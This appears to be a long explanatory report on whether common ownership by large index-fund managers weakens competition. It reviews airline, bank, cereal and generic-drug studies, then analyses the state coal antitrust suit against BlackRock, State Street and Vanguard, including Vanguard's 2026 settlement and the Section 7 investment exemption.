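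The extended index explained changes in fees much better than the ordinary HHI, which explained almost none of them. When the extended index rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, the monthly fee on an interest-bearing checking account rose by 56 cents, or 4.6%. The balance customers had to keep to avoid the fee rose by $408, or 9.5%. Savings certificates also paid less relative to Treasury bonds, but the interest rate on checking accounts had no significant relationship with the index.

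This index contains market shares too, so the study also used the growth of index funds. When savers put money into these funds, the funds' ownership of listed banks in a stock index grows, whatever those banks charge their customers, while private banks gain no index fund ownership. Common ownership therefore grew faster in some counties than in others for reasons unrelated to local fees. The study found that fees and thresholds rose more where index fund growth had increased common ownership more.

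Listed banks differ from private ones in many ways and may have raised their fees for other reasons. To check this, the study compared the same bank's prices in different counties. The fee and threshold results were less statistically significant in this comparison, partly because large banks vary their fees little between places.

Gramlich and Grundl (2017), in *Estimating the Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about the same industry. The two Federal Reserve economists left market shares out of the explanation. They tested whether a bank that gave less weight to its own profits, and more to its rivals', paid lower rates on savings certificates and took in fewer deposits, as would be expected if competition had weakened.

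Gramlich and Grundl found that the direction of the effect on deposit rates changed with the length of the certificate and how they calculated the weights. The effect was always small. Moving a bank from weighing only its rivals' profits to weighing only its own shifted its three-month rate by at most two percentage points in the national ranking of banks. Azar, Raina and Schmalz had found a 2.9-point shift for twelve-month certificates from a much smaller change in their index. Where Gramlich and Grundl found lower rates, deposits often stayed the same or grew, which doesn't look like reduced competition.

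They called their findings preliminary because of errors in the ownership data. Form 13F filings show an implausible fall in BlackRock's share of the listed banks, from 5.5% in 2013 to 1.4% in 2014. Such errors tend to hide a real effect, so the small estimates are weaker evidence against an effect of common ownership than they first appear. The study also did not examine account fees, where Azar, Raina and Schmalz found their clearest results.

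### Cereal, generic drugs and many industries at once

Breakfast cereal is a natural place to look for softer competition, since four companies have about 85% of the market, according to KAZU (2021), a public radio station. In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) asked which theory of the companies' behaviour better explains the prices shoppers pay, whereas the airline and bank studies asked whether prices rise with an index.

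The method begins with scanner data from shops, which show how many customers a brand loses when its price rises and which brands they buy instead. From these data, each theory predicts how far above cost each cereal should be priced. The predicted margin is higher if managers follow the profit weights than if they maximise only their own company's profit. Subtracting the predicted margin from the actual price gives the production cost that the theory implies.

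If a theory is correct, the costs it implies may rise with the price of grain, but they shouldn't change merely because a competitor has launched a new brand or been bought by a new owner. Backus and colleagues used this test to compare the theories in pairs, and the theory that each company maximises its own profit fitted the data better. They also calculated that prices would be considerably higher if companies followed the profit weights, so the effect they were testing for was large. The result is good evidence against the full common ownership model in this industry, but it doesn't show that the effect is exactly zero, and it relies on accurate estimates of how shoppers respond to prices.

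Besides charging higher prices, companies with shared owners might invest less, innovate less or stay out of each other's markets, as Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019) point out in *The Common Ownership Hypothesis*. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2018) tested the effect on market entry in the pharmaceutical industry, where companies must decide whether to sell a cheaper generic version of a brand-name drug when it loses its legal protection. They found that a company was less likely to do so if it shared more owners with the maker of the brand. Entry by one generic producer can take a lot of profit from the brand, so shared owners have more at stake in this decision than in a small price change.

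Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2021) found no robust relationship between common ownership and profitability, prices or other forms of competition across a broad range of industries. A study on this scale can miss an effect confined to a few concentrated industries, and the official classifications used to define industries often group companies that don't really compete. But the result makes it unlikely that common ownership has raised prices substantially across the economy. Azar and Vives, however, cite work by Banal-Estañol, Seldeslachts and Vives that found effects similar to their own in a large sample of industries, using less detailed price data.

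### Executive pay and direct evidence of influence

Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz reported different findings on executive pay in two versions of their study. In the 2016 version, they reported that executives in industries with more common ownership received more pay when their competitors did well. In the 2018 version, as Azar, Raina and Schmalz describe it, they instead found a weaker link between pay and performance. Both findings are consistent with softer competition, but they describe different incentives.

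Gramlich and Grundl report that other early studies also conflicted, as Liang agreed with the original version and Kong found the opposite. Gramlich and Grundl suggest comparing pay with the profit weights themselves, because using the MHHI introduces the market share problem from the airline dispute. When a company gains customers, both its MHHI and its bonuses may change without any influence from its shareholders.

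Direct evidence of investors' influence comes mainly from individual cases. Azar and Vives cite Shekita's collection of thirty cases in which common owners affected what companies did, including Condon's account of investors who pressed oil companies into adopting emissions-cutting targets. These cases answer the objection that large investors have no real power over companies, but they don't establish that investors use that power to weaken competition. Azar and Vives take no position on how ownership affects fares.

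### The estimated cost to the economy

*A Tale of Two Networks* (Ederer and Pellegrino, 2022) tries to estimate how much common ownership might harm the US economy. It combines data on the accounts and shareholders of listed US companies with a measure of how closely the companies compete, based on how similarly they describe their products. It then calculates how much the companies would produce under the actual profit weights and how much they would produce if each maximized only its own profit.

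In the model, common ownership reduced total surplus, the combined benefit to buyers and producers, by between 3.5% and 13.2% in 2021. The loss had grown about ninefold since 1995, and common ownership had also shifted much of the remaining surplus from consumers to companies. The range is wide because the model can translate shareholdings into control in several ways.

These figures give the cost if the theory is right. Ederer and Pellegrino assumed that managers follow the profit weights and did not test this, so their estimates don't strengthen the evidence from airlines or weaken the evidence from cereal. The estimates also depend on what companies are free to change. In *Characteristics Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, companies choose their products' design as well as their output. Companies with shared owners can then avoid competing by making their products more different, without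 necessarily producing less, and buyers could gain or lose as a result.

The case for a large effect across the economy is weak, because it depends mostly on models and the broadest direct study found nothing robust. There is better evidence of some effect in particular markets, especially on airline fares and the entry of generic drugs, though the newest airline estimates are much smaller than the first ones. José Azar is an author of every airline and banking study described here that found higher prices. He and his co-authors have corrected their own methods and published estimates that weaken their original claim, so his involvement is no reason to dismiss the studies. Still, confirmation by a separate group would add more than another version of the same analysis.

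### Applying the evidence to coal and AI

These results don't necessarily apply to other industries. Even within banking, two groups of economists disagree about the size and direction of common ownership's effect, and cereal showed no sign of an effect despite having few sellers and shared owners. Showing that common ownership raised the price of coal requires evidence from the coal industry.

An expert could enter the coal companies' shareholdings into the model and calculate a predicted price increase, but this would be of little use in a dispute because the calculation assumes that managers follow the profit weights, which the other side would deny. Testing that assumption requires cases to compare. Azar and Vives could follow about 48,000 combinations of airline and route, many with different ownership at different times. Coal has far fewer producers and regional markets, and a researcher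 would have to separate the influence of shareholders from the effects of changing natural gas prices, environmental rules and power station closures. The cereal method might work better because it can be used in a single market, but it requires good data on buyers and costs.

AI would be harder still to study, because a handful of frontier developers sell the same models across the country and abroad, leaving no separate routes or counties to compare. Prices and quality change so much with each new model that an ownership effect of 2% would be impossible to see. The airline, bank and cereal studies also never measured the outcomes that matter most to people concerned about safety, such as how long a company tests a model before release. The work on generic drugs comes closest, because it examines whether companies launch a product at all. It gives some reason to think that shared owners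 could affect such decisions, but a drug company that stays out of a market leaves its competitor's profits intact for years, whereas an AI developer that delays a release may only lose customers to a developer with different owners.

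## The coal suit against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard

A lawsuit in federal court in Tyler, Texas, raises both antitrust objections. Thirteen Republican attorneys general accuse the Big Three of using their shares in coal companies and their membership in climate initiatives to hold down coal production and so raise energy prices. Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting anything. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case, and no court has decided whether the accusation is true.

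### The congressional investigations

Republican politicians had been attacking climate initiatives on antitrust grounds for about two years before Texas sued. BlackRock and State Street joined CA100+ in 2020, and all three managers joined NZAM in the spring of 2021. NZAM's pledge of net-zero emissions by 2050 left little future for coal. Also in 2021, Texas passed a law that bars state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. Texas later blacklisted BlackRock under that law, as Bernd (2026) recounts in *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*.

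In December 2022, Republicans on the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to the leaders of CA100+ to ask whether its work broke antitrust law. Their party took control of the House a month later, which gave them the power to demand documents. The committee subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street at the end of 2023. In June 2024 the majority published *Climate Control*, a report calling the initiative's organisers and members a "climate cartel". The committee's Democrats replied with a report rejecting the theory.

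Neither report had legal force, but a congressional committee can publish private emails and minutes that a plaintiff would normally see only after filing a suit and surviving a motion to dismiss.

### The complaint and the coal holdings

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton and ten other state attorneys general filed the complaint on November 27, 2024. Louisiana and Oklahoma joined when the states amended it on January 16, 2025, bringing the number of states to 13.

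The suit concerns nine listed companies. Two of them, Vistra Energy and Black Hills Corporation, are mainly power companies that also own mines, and a third, Warrior Met Coal, sells its coal to steelmakers. The other six are Peabody Energy, Arch Resources, CONSOL Energy, NACCO Industries, Hallador Energy and Alpha Metallurgical Resources. Farah (2026), in *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard*, counts eight companies, perhaps because Arch and CONSOL merged in January 2025.

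*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, includes the states' figures. Together, the three managers own between 24.94% and 34.19% of each of seven companies, 10.85% of an eighth and 8.30% of a ninth. BlackRock is the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine. Vanguard ranks first or second in seven, and State Street ranks in the top five in seven.

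The states bring two federal antitrust claims, one under Section 7 over the purchase and use of the shares, and one under Section 1 over an alleged agreement among the managers to work together. They say the managers' pressure cut output and raised prices between 2019 and 2022 in the markets for thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, and for coal from the southern Powder River Basin, a mining region in Wyoming.

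The suit also includes claims under the states' own antitrust laws. Separately, five states accused BlackRock alone of misleading savers by advertising certain funds as having no environmental, social and governance (ESG) strategy while using those funds' shares to pursue climate goals. These claims concern what BlackRock told its customers, so a state could win on them even if the managers never coordinated.

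The states want damages, restitution, civil penalties and court orders to stop the conduct. The orders sought in the original complaint included divestiture, a forced sale of shares, according to the Climate Litigation Database's page *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. Divestiture would be the most disruptive remedy. If the three managers had to sell a quarter of a coal company's shares quickly, the price would probably fall, which would hurt the company and its other owners.

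### The attempt to have the case dismissed

On March 17, 2025, the three managers asked the court to dismiss the case. They called the allegations "half-baked and untested" legal theories, according to Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*, and said the complaint gave no example of them telling a coal company to produce less.

On May 22 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal antitrust law, filed a joint statement supporting the states. The agencies did not become parties to the suit, but the judge, Jeremy Kernodle, let the government take part in the hearing on June 9. At the hearing a defence lawyer, Gregg Costa, called the antitrust claims "unprecedented", according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025). Kernodle also questioned whether pressing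 companies for more detailed climate disclosures was enough for the suit to proceed, according to Law360's case page, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

On August 1, 2025, the judge let 18 of the states' 21 counts go ahead, including every antitrust count. He dismissed three counts under state consumer laws but left BlackRock facing such claims from Texas, Montana, Iowa and Nebraska. He found that the states had plausibly alleged that the managers used their shares in a way that forfeits the investment exemption, that they agreed to do so, and that competition suffered.

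At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win. Kernodle wrote that the states might fail to prove their case. They had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, and he described the circumstantial evidence as "a close call", ESG Today reported.

The managers then had to answer the allegations one by one, and in September BlackRock told the court that coal production had fallen because demand from power stations had been declining for years. The states filed a second amended complaint on January 5, 2026. In February a BlackRock shareholder sued the company's directors, including chief executive Larry Fink, accusing them of exposing BlackRock to litigation by joining the alleged pressure campaign, according to Bloomberg Tax's *BlackRock Investor Sues Board Over Coal Antitrust Claims* (2026).

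### Vanguard's settlement

Vanguard left the case on February 25, 2026. Its *Settlement Agreement* (2026), published by the Missouri Attorney General, names all 13 states. News reports disagree about the number, and ESG Dive gives 11, the number of states in the original complaint.

Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million, or about $2.3 million per state if they share it equally. That is a tiny sum for a company that manages over $13 trillion, and the agreement rules out any further payment. Vanguard also expressly denied wrongdoing. In return, the states released it from the coal claims and all other climate-related antitrust and consumer protection claims, in any industry, that they could have based on the same facts up to the date of signing.

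For the next five years, Vanguard must follow the agreement's "passivity commitments" when its own US funds vote or talk to US companies. It may not try to direct a company's strategy or operations, or urge it to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions. It may not nominate directors, file shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders for their votes. It also may not threaten to sell shares to get its way, though an index fund can hardly make that threat. It must publish its votes at least four times a year.

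Vanguard must also begin every meeting with a company by explaining that its funds are passive investors and do not intend to influence the company's strategy. It must add that its support for directors does not depend on anything discussed in the meeting and that it cannot say how it will vote.

Under another commitment, Vanguard and its US subsidiaries must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a United Nations-backed network of investors. They must also stay out of any organisation that advocates specific "output or emissions targets" or requires climate pledges from its members. The agreement names NZAM, CA100+ and Ceres, a non-profit that helps to run CA100+. The ban on output targets is not limited to coal or energy, so it would also keep Vanguard out of a group that wanted companies in another industry to limit production.

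Vanguard may still vote and hold meetings on corporate governance, board oversight and the material risk disclosures that the securities regulator requires. But these activities must protect or promote long-term value "at the particular company in question". That wording is hard to reconcile with the idea of a universal owner, because Vanguard would need to show that a safety measure was good for the company itself and not only for the rest of the portfolio.

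The promise on voting choice lasts longer than the others. By the end of June 2027, Vanguard must make reasonable efforts to offer voting choice in funds that hold at least half of the US shares covered by the agreement, and it must keep offering it until at least June 2032. The choices must include voting with management. All three managers already ran such programmes, so Missouri Attorney General Catherine Hanaway was wrong to call this a first for the industry.

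Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) argues that most of the commitments describe what large managers already do, and that the real target was membership in climate groups. The law firm advises asset managers, so it has some reason to reassure them, but much of its argument is right. Vanguard had left NZAM in 2022 and had never joined CA100+, so the ban on joining such groups mostly confirmed an earlier choice. Leaving the PRI was a real change, and so was turning existing practices into promises that 13 states can enforce. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* points out, however, that the deal is a contract and not a court judgment.

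The evidence may be the most valuable part for the states. Vanguard must hand over documents from up to eight employees, along with its records on coal companies and its communications with the climate groups from 2020 to 2024. The states may also question up to three current or former staff under oath. Vanguard's files are an obvious place to look for evidence of any agreement among the three managers. If they contain none, BlackRock and State Street will be able to say so at trial.

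### Where the case stands in December 2026

In March 2026, the two remaining defendants took a narrower approach and asked for partial judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the written claims and answers. Their request targeted claims that rest on what people paid for electricity. Damages under federal antitrust law generally go to whoever bought directly from the sellers at fault, and households never bought the coal. Power companies buy it, burn it along with other fuels and sell electricity at prices that regulators or wholesale markets help to set.

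The states opposed the motion on April 13. They said the defendants had misapplied the Supreme Court decision they relied on, according to Perera's *Red State AGs Fight Bid To Trim Suit Against BlackRock* (2026). BlackRock and State Street answered in early May that the states were defending "almost none of the damages" named in their complaint, as quoted in MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026). A win for the defendants could greatly reduce the money at stake but would not end the case, because the rule on indirect buyers limits damages and does not generally stop a court from ordering investors to change their conduct.

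The motion is the last major step reported, and the coming change of attorney general may now matter more than the judge's decision on it. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, was elected Texas attorney general in November 2026 and succeeds Paxton in January. He plans to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signalled that he will not continue some of the more controversial ones, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026).

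Paxton's office has also been dropping cases. In mid-November, *Ken Paxton drops lawsuit seeking to ban CAIR from Texas* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that it had dropped its case against the Council on American-Islamic Relations and several others. A week later, *Paxton Drops CAIR Terror Designation Suit, Trans Care Cases* (Focal News, 2026) reported that it had also dropped suits against two doctors, the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue, the immigration group Jolt and the college sports association NCAA. Neither list included the coal suit, so it is apparently still pending with Texas as lead plaintiff. Johnson has not said publicly what he will do with it.

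If Texas withdrew, the other 12 states would keep their claims, because each state sues in its own right and on behalf of its own residents. Since BlackRock and State Street have filed answers, Texas would need their agreement or the judge's permission to drop its claims, and the two companies would have little reason to refuse.

But the remaining states would lose a good deal without Texas. More than two-fifths of the people in the 13 states live there, so any damages for households would shrink. The Texas consumer claim against BlackRock would also drop out of the case, leaving those from Montana, Iowa and Nebraska. Another state would have to take over the work and cost of leading a large antitrust case.

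They are better placed to do so than they might seem. Cooper & Kirk, one of Texas's outside law firms, also represents Montana, and Vanguard must give its documents to all the plaintiffs. Some of the other states have also said they want to continue. After the settlement, Louisiana Attorney General Liz Murrill said the focus would shift to BlackRock and State Street. BlackRock told investors in its annual report in February that it could not estimate its possible losses from legal proceedings but did not expect them to have a material effect.

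### Why asset managers left the climate alliances

Paxton and his allies credit the suit with driving large investors out of climate politics. The dates support only part of that.

| Date | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Vanguard leaves NZAM | Two years before the suit |
| February 2024 | State Street leaves CA100+, and BlackRock moves its membership to its international arm | Nine months before the suit |
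| January 2025 | BlackRock leaves NZAM | Six weeks after the suit |
| January 2026 | Vanguard splits its stewardship between two subsidiaries | During the suit |
| February 2026 | Vanguard agrees to leave the PRI | A term of the settlement |

Vanguard had a more immediate reason to leave NZAM in 2022. A group of Republican attorneys general had just asked the federal energy regulator not to renew Vanguard's permission to hold large stakes in power companies, citing its NZAM membership. Vanguard said it left to make clear that it spoke independently on climate risk.

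The departures from CA100+ in 2024 followed the congressional subpoenas, but also a change in the initiative. It had previously concentrated on disclosure and targets, but in its new phase it asked members to press companies to carry out plans for cutting emissions. State Street said the new phase conflicted with its independent approach to voting and engagement. JPMorgan's asset management arm, which is not a defendant in the coal suit, left at the same time.

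The suit probably contributed to BlackRock's departure from NZAM. BlackRock told clients that its membership had caused confusion and led to legal inquiries from public officials. But Donald Trump had won the presidency two months earlier, and the six largest American banks, none of them defendants, left a similar alliance for banks within weeks of BlackRock's departure, so there must have been other causes too. NZAM suspended its activities a few days after BlackRock left, and later reopened with a looser pledge.

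BlackRock also had business to win back in Texas. A state school endowment had withdrawn $8.5 billion that BlackRock managed in March 2024, and the state kept the company on its blacklist until the summer of 2025. In May 2026, Bernd reports, Fink appeared beside Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians, while the state's attorney general was still suing BlackRock.

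Voting changed even earlier. By its own count, BlackRock supported nearly half of environmental and social shareholder proposals in 2021, about 7% in 2023 and 4% in the year to June 2024, all before the complaint. BlackRock said many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or would do nothing for shareholders, though political pressure may have led it to that view sooner.

The settlement requires separation only between Vanguard's stewardship staff and the outside firms that manage some of its funds. It does not require the two separate stewardship teams that Vanguard set up in January 2026, and the passivity commitments bind both of the subsidiaries concerned. Managers have another reason to divide their votes this way, because teams that act independently may be able to report their holdings separately under US securities rules.

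Those rules have also changed what investors say in meetings. In February 2025 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that large shareholders who pressured management might lose the right to use a short disclosure form meant for passive investors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they could still say. The statement that Vanguard must now read before its meetings closely follows the SEC staff's guidance.

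Vanguard's payment, its exit from the PRI and its five years of formal commitments are therefore the only changes that clearly came from the suit. The wider retreat began earlier and had several causes, some of which would remain if every state dropped the case. In October 2026 the SEC published a report on the campaign that had put climate-minded directors on ExxonMobil's board in 2021. The report warned institutional investors that acting together to influence companies could bring them more scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

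## When holding or voting shares breaks the law

The states' Section 7 claim is the more novel of their two federal antitrust claims, because it does not depend on an agreement between the managers. Section 7 covers not only the purchase of stock but also its use, "by the voting or granting of proxies or otherwise", where either may substantially reduce competition. (A proxy lets one person cast another's vote.)

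Section 7's words about voting date from 1914, when Congress was worried about holding companies that owned several competitors. Congress forbade a company to buy stock in two or more others if the purchase, or the use of the shares, might lessen competition between them. That describes common ownership fairly well, though the holding companies of the time usually wanted control. Enforcers have since used Section 7 mostly against mergers, so courts have seldom had to decide how it applies to an investor with 10% or 20% of a company.

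### Du Pont's stake in General Motors

The leading case on minority stakes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1957). Du Pont, an explosives maker looking for new markets, bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 for about $49 million. Its treasurer had recommended the purchase, writing that it would "undoubtedly secure for us" the car maker's business in paint, varnish, celluloid and artificial leather. Du Pont's former sales manager then became a vice-president of General Motors and kept track of which divisions bought from du Pont. By 1947 du Pont supplied 68% of the paints and other finishes that General Motors used and 38.5% of its fabrics.

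The government sued in 1949, some thirty years after the purchases. After a trial of nearly seven months, the judge found that du Pont did not control General Motors and had not limited its choice of suppliers. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to two, with three justices taking no part. The majority held that Section 7 applies to stock in any company, whether or not it is a competitor, and that the government can sue whenever a threat to competition appears, no matter how long ago the stock was bought. The government does not have to prove that anyone meant to do harm. The majority accepted that executives at both companies had acted honourably, but concluded that du Pont had "purposely employed its stock" to become the main supplier. It added that du Pont's 23% stake gave it more influence because the rest was spread among more than 436,000 shareholders, 92% of whom had 100 shares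 or fewer.

The Supreme Court later made du Pont give up the shares, as EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Orders Du Pont to Disburse GM Holdings* recounts. The case is good authority that a minority stake can be enough to break the law. It fits the coal suit less closely, because du Pont sold products to General Motors and had its own people in senior positions there. The Big Three sell nothing to the coal companies, and the states do not accuse them of putting anyone on a coal company's board.

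### Holding shares without control

BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard argued that the states had to trace the alleged harm to a particular purchase of shares. That requirement would make a claim against an index fund almost impossible, because these funds repeatedly buy small amounts of the same stock. Judge Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas rejected the argument. He relied on a 1975 Supreme Court ruling that "acquisition" in Section 7 means holding as well as obtaining, and noted that du Pont had also bought its stake in several blocks. A stake that was lawful when the investor bought it can therefore become unlawful later, without another purchase.

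Kernodle also rejected the idea that Section 7 applies only to mergers and controlling stakes. In a 1967 case about a 20% stake in a railway business, the Supreme Court had held that a company can violate the Clayton Act without acquiring control of another.

*Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025), which the FTC and Justice Department filed in support of the states, cites two precedents closer to fund management. In the 1970s the Justice Department sued a Cleveland bank that held 27% of one company and 14% of its competitor in accounts it managed for clients. The court dismissed the claim after one of the companies sold its competing business, so it never decided whether the holdings were illegal. In 2007 the FTC challenged two private equity firms that jointly owned half of Magellan, an energy company, and wanted 22.6% of its competitor Kinder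 Morgan. The firms settled by promising not to influence Magellan. These cases show that enforcers have long thought Section 7 covers financial investors, but neither produced a ruling against one.

### Influence and conduct in the coal case

To decide whether the states had described a violation, Kernodle first considered the managers' influence. In seven of the nine coal companies, the managers' combined stake is larger than du Pont's 23%, and he thought that was enough to make influence plausible.

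This step is much weaker against any single manager. Hanawalt and Fitch point out that BlackRock holds no more than 16% of any of the companies. Adding the three managers' stakes together makes sense if they acted together, but the states must prove that for their Section 1 claim. If the states fail, du Pont's 23% becomes a much less useful comparison. The Section 7 claim might still survive, because no court has set a minimum stake. The federal agencies say only that the stake must be large enough for its holder to exert an anticompetitive influence on the company's decisions.

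Kernodle then turned to conduct. The states point to the managers' climate pledges, public statements, votes and meetings. BlackRock and State Street voted against several coal company directors or withheld their votes. BlackRock said some of those votes were because a company's climate disclosures or targets fell short. Vanguard met with at least four of the companies and had published a paper stating that reaching the Paris Agreement's climate targets would require companies to produce less thermal coal.

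None of the votes described in the order was on how much coal to mine. The states link them to output by arguing that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by cutting production. Kernodle had to accept that at this stage, and he also accepted the states' figures on prices and output as a plausible sign of harm. At trial the states will have to show that the companies understood the votes as pressure to mine less, and that they mined less as a result.

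### The two conditions of the investment exemption

The investment exemption applies only if the investor bought the shares solely for investment and is not using them to substantially lessen competition or to attempt to do so. Kernodle found that the states had plausibly alleged that the investors failed the second condition, so he did not need to decide what "solely for investment" means.

That question could matter a great deal in another case. The managers say a purchase qualifies if the buyer wants dividends and a higher share price rather than control over the company's daily affairs. The federal agencies say that "solely" excludes any second motive, and that a plan to influence management significantly disqualifies the buyer. Both sides cite *Tracinda*, a 1979 case. The judge treated a plan to take over management as the deciding factor but recognised that investors can have purposes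 other than investment or control. An index fund has the easiest answer, because it buys a stock when the stock is in the index. An active fund chooses what to buy, which leaves more room for argument about its reasons.

On the use of shares, the managers first claimed that the exemption gave passive minority investors "bright-line protection". At the hearing they conceded that even an institution could lose it through what it did with its shares, but maintained that this would take something drastic, such as demanding board seats or preparing a full takeover. Kernodle disagreed, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly and the words "voting or otherwise" cover any deliberate use of shares that lessens competition or is an attempt to do so. A manager can therefore vote at every annual meeting and keep the exemption, provided that it does not use its votes to lessen competition or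 to try to.

This reading seems to give the exemption little effect, since the facts that prove a violation also defeat the defence. The federal agencies sensibly answer that the exemption stops a court from examining the effect of the purchase itself. Suppose economists proved that fares rose because one fund owned 10% of two airlines, although the fund never voted or spoke to either. The fund might be liable for that effect without the exemption, but the exemption would require a plaintiff to point to something the fund did with its shares. This strongly protects a truly passive owner against the structural objection.

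The states accuse the managers of acquiring and using shares to reduce competition, and Kernodle stressed that "mere common ownership" of competitors was not the alleged violation. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no court had addressed whether common ownership can violate Section 7. He found nothing in the statute to rule it out and cited a leading antitrust treatise in support. But a ruling by one trial judge on a motion to dismiss does not bind other courts, so the structural objection on its own remains untested.

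### Where the federal agencies drew the line

The agencies' statement was their first in a federal court on common shareholdings, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission File Statement of Interest*. The Federal Trade Commission reported that its members approved the statement 2–0, with one recusal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced the statement as part of a fight against "left-wing ideologues", but the legal argument is more careful than his announcement.

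The agencies treat much stewardship as typical asset-manager behaviour. A manager can discuss board size, pay policies and public reporting with a company and keep the exemption. An active investor who pushes a company to change its strategy gives up the exemption but breaks no law unless competition suffers. The agencies object when an investor with shares in several competitors discourages them from competing and their customers are harmed. They took no position on when acquiring such shares might raise a Section 7 problem if the investor doesn't then use them anticompetitively.

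One of their examples shows why a universal owner would find this distinction hard to observe. An investor may press a company to leave one market for a more profitable one, they say, even though output in the first market falls. The same pressure could be illegal if the investor also held shares in a competitor that stood to gain from the exit. A hedge fund with one holding in the industry can easily stay within the law. The Big Three hold shares in nearly all the listed competitors, so almost any strategic advice they give could help another company in their portfolios.

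Disclosure is another difficult case. The agencies list public reporting among the ordinary subjects of engagement, yet several of the votes in the coal suit were about poor disclosure. The agencies distinguish those votes from ordinary engagement because the states say the managers wanted the information to check that production was falling. A manager could therefore ask two companies the same question and be safe in only one case, depending on why it asked and what followed.

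In *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules*, the lawyers Dulani and Warr (2025) welcomed the statement as the agencies' first explicit confirmation that an investor can discuss governance and still count as passive. SIFMA, a trade association for banks, brokers and asset managers, also welcomed the protection for ordinary investing but denied that the managers had done anything beyond that. The Investment Company Institute, a fund industry group, called the agencies' arguments "specious" in its *ICI Statement on FTC and DOJ Filing in Texas Case* (2025).

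### The fund industry's objections

Both associations had already filed briefs as amici curiae, outsiders who offer a court their views. The Investment Company Institute (2025), which represents investment funds, argued that the states had misunderstood who owns the shares. It said the shares belong to the funds, and the managers must vote them in each client's interest. One client may have bought an energy fund hoping coal companies will prosper, while another has no energy shares. Many clients also own shares in companies that buy energy, and would lose money if energy prices rose.

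That last point seriously challenges the alleged profit motive, for the same reason that airline owners with stakes in other industries may want lower fares. The argument about ownership is less convincing. Section 7 covers shares that someone acquires "directly or indirectly", as well as their use. The managers decide how to vote most of these shares, even though they don't own them.

The institute also relied on a 2024 ruling from another federal court in Texas. The FTC had sued Welsh Carson, a private equity firm, over its minority stake in an anaesthesia company that had allegedly bought up competitors. The judge dismissed the firm from the case and noted that the FTC had found no precedent for holding a minority investor liable for the company's conduct, "however hands on" that investor was. The coal suit differs because the states accuse the managers of using their own shares in several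 competitors, but the ruling shows that judges may be reluctant to extend Section 7 to new kinds of investor.

*Brief of Amicus Curiae the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association* (SIFMA, 2025) made the fullest argument for the right to vote shares. According to SIFMA, no court has held that voting a non-controlling stake is by itself inconsistent with investment. It quotes Senator George Norris, who told Congress in 1914 that nobody wanted to stop savings banks from investing in competing companies "if they do not use that method for controlling the corporations". Norris's remark supports SIFMA's view that control is the test, but the law Congress passed refers to using shares to lessen competition, and the Supreme Court has since held that a violation does not require control.

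The strongest objections concern the remedy. If managers had to sell shares in competing companies, a broad index fund could no longer follow its index, and savers would pay trading costs and taxes on the sales. If managers stopped voting instead, activist investors would gain power, as would proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote but own no shares. SIFMA also asks how an investor would know which companies compete, especially when each sells many products.

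These are good reasons not to make common ownership itself illegal, but they matter less in a case about conduct. Vanguard's settlement restricts how it votes and talks to companies but doesn't require it to sell any shares. Kernodle thought the industry's fears were overstated, and said that an industry that wants an exemption from the usual antitrust rules should ask Congress for one.

### How much harm a plaintiff must prove

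In a merger case, the government need only show that harm is reasonably probable. Hanawalt and Fitch argue that a claim against a passive investor should require evidence of actual harm. Courts stop mergers early because merged companies are hard to separate. An investor can sell shares or change its voting policy much more easily, so there is less need to act before harm occurs.

They find some support in the federal agencies' statement. The agencies wrote that a claim about the use of stock should include evidence of what happened after the purchase, and that the states' theory covers only uses that "in fact cause anticompetitive effects". But the agencies also quoted the Supreme Court's view in the du Pont case that a plaintiff can sue as soon as a threat is evident. Hanawalt and Fitch complain that this leaves the standard unclear.

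Their practical argument is better than their legal one. An investor loses the exemption by attempting to lessen competition, even if the attempt fails. The U.S. Supreme Court also held that a violation can occur before any harm does. Still, losing the exemption does not make an investor liable, because the plaintiff must also prove that competition may suffer substantially. A court that applied that requirement loosely could punish investors for a climate pledge that never changed a company's plans.

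Kernodle described the test as one of reasonable probability, but found that the states had also alleged actual harm, so he did not have to choose between the standards at this stage. The choice could decide the case at trial if the states can show that the managers wanted less coal but cannot show that any company mined less because of them.

### Proposals for stricter and looser rules

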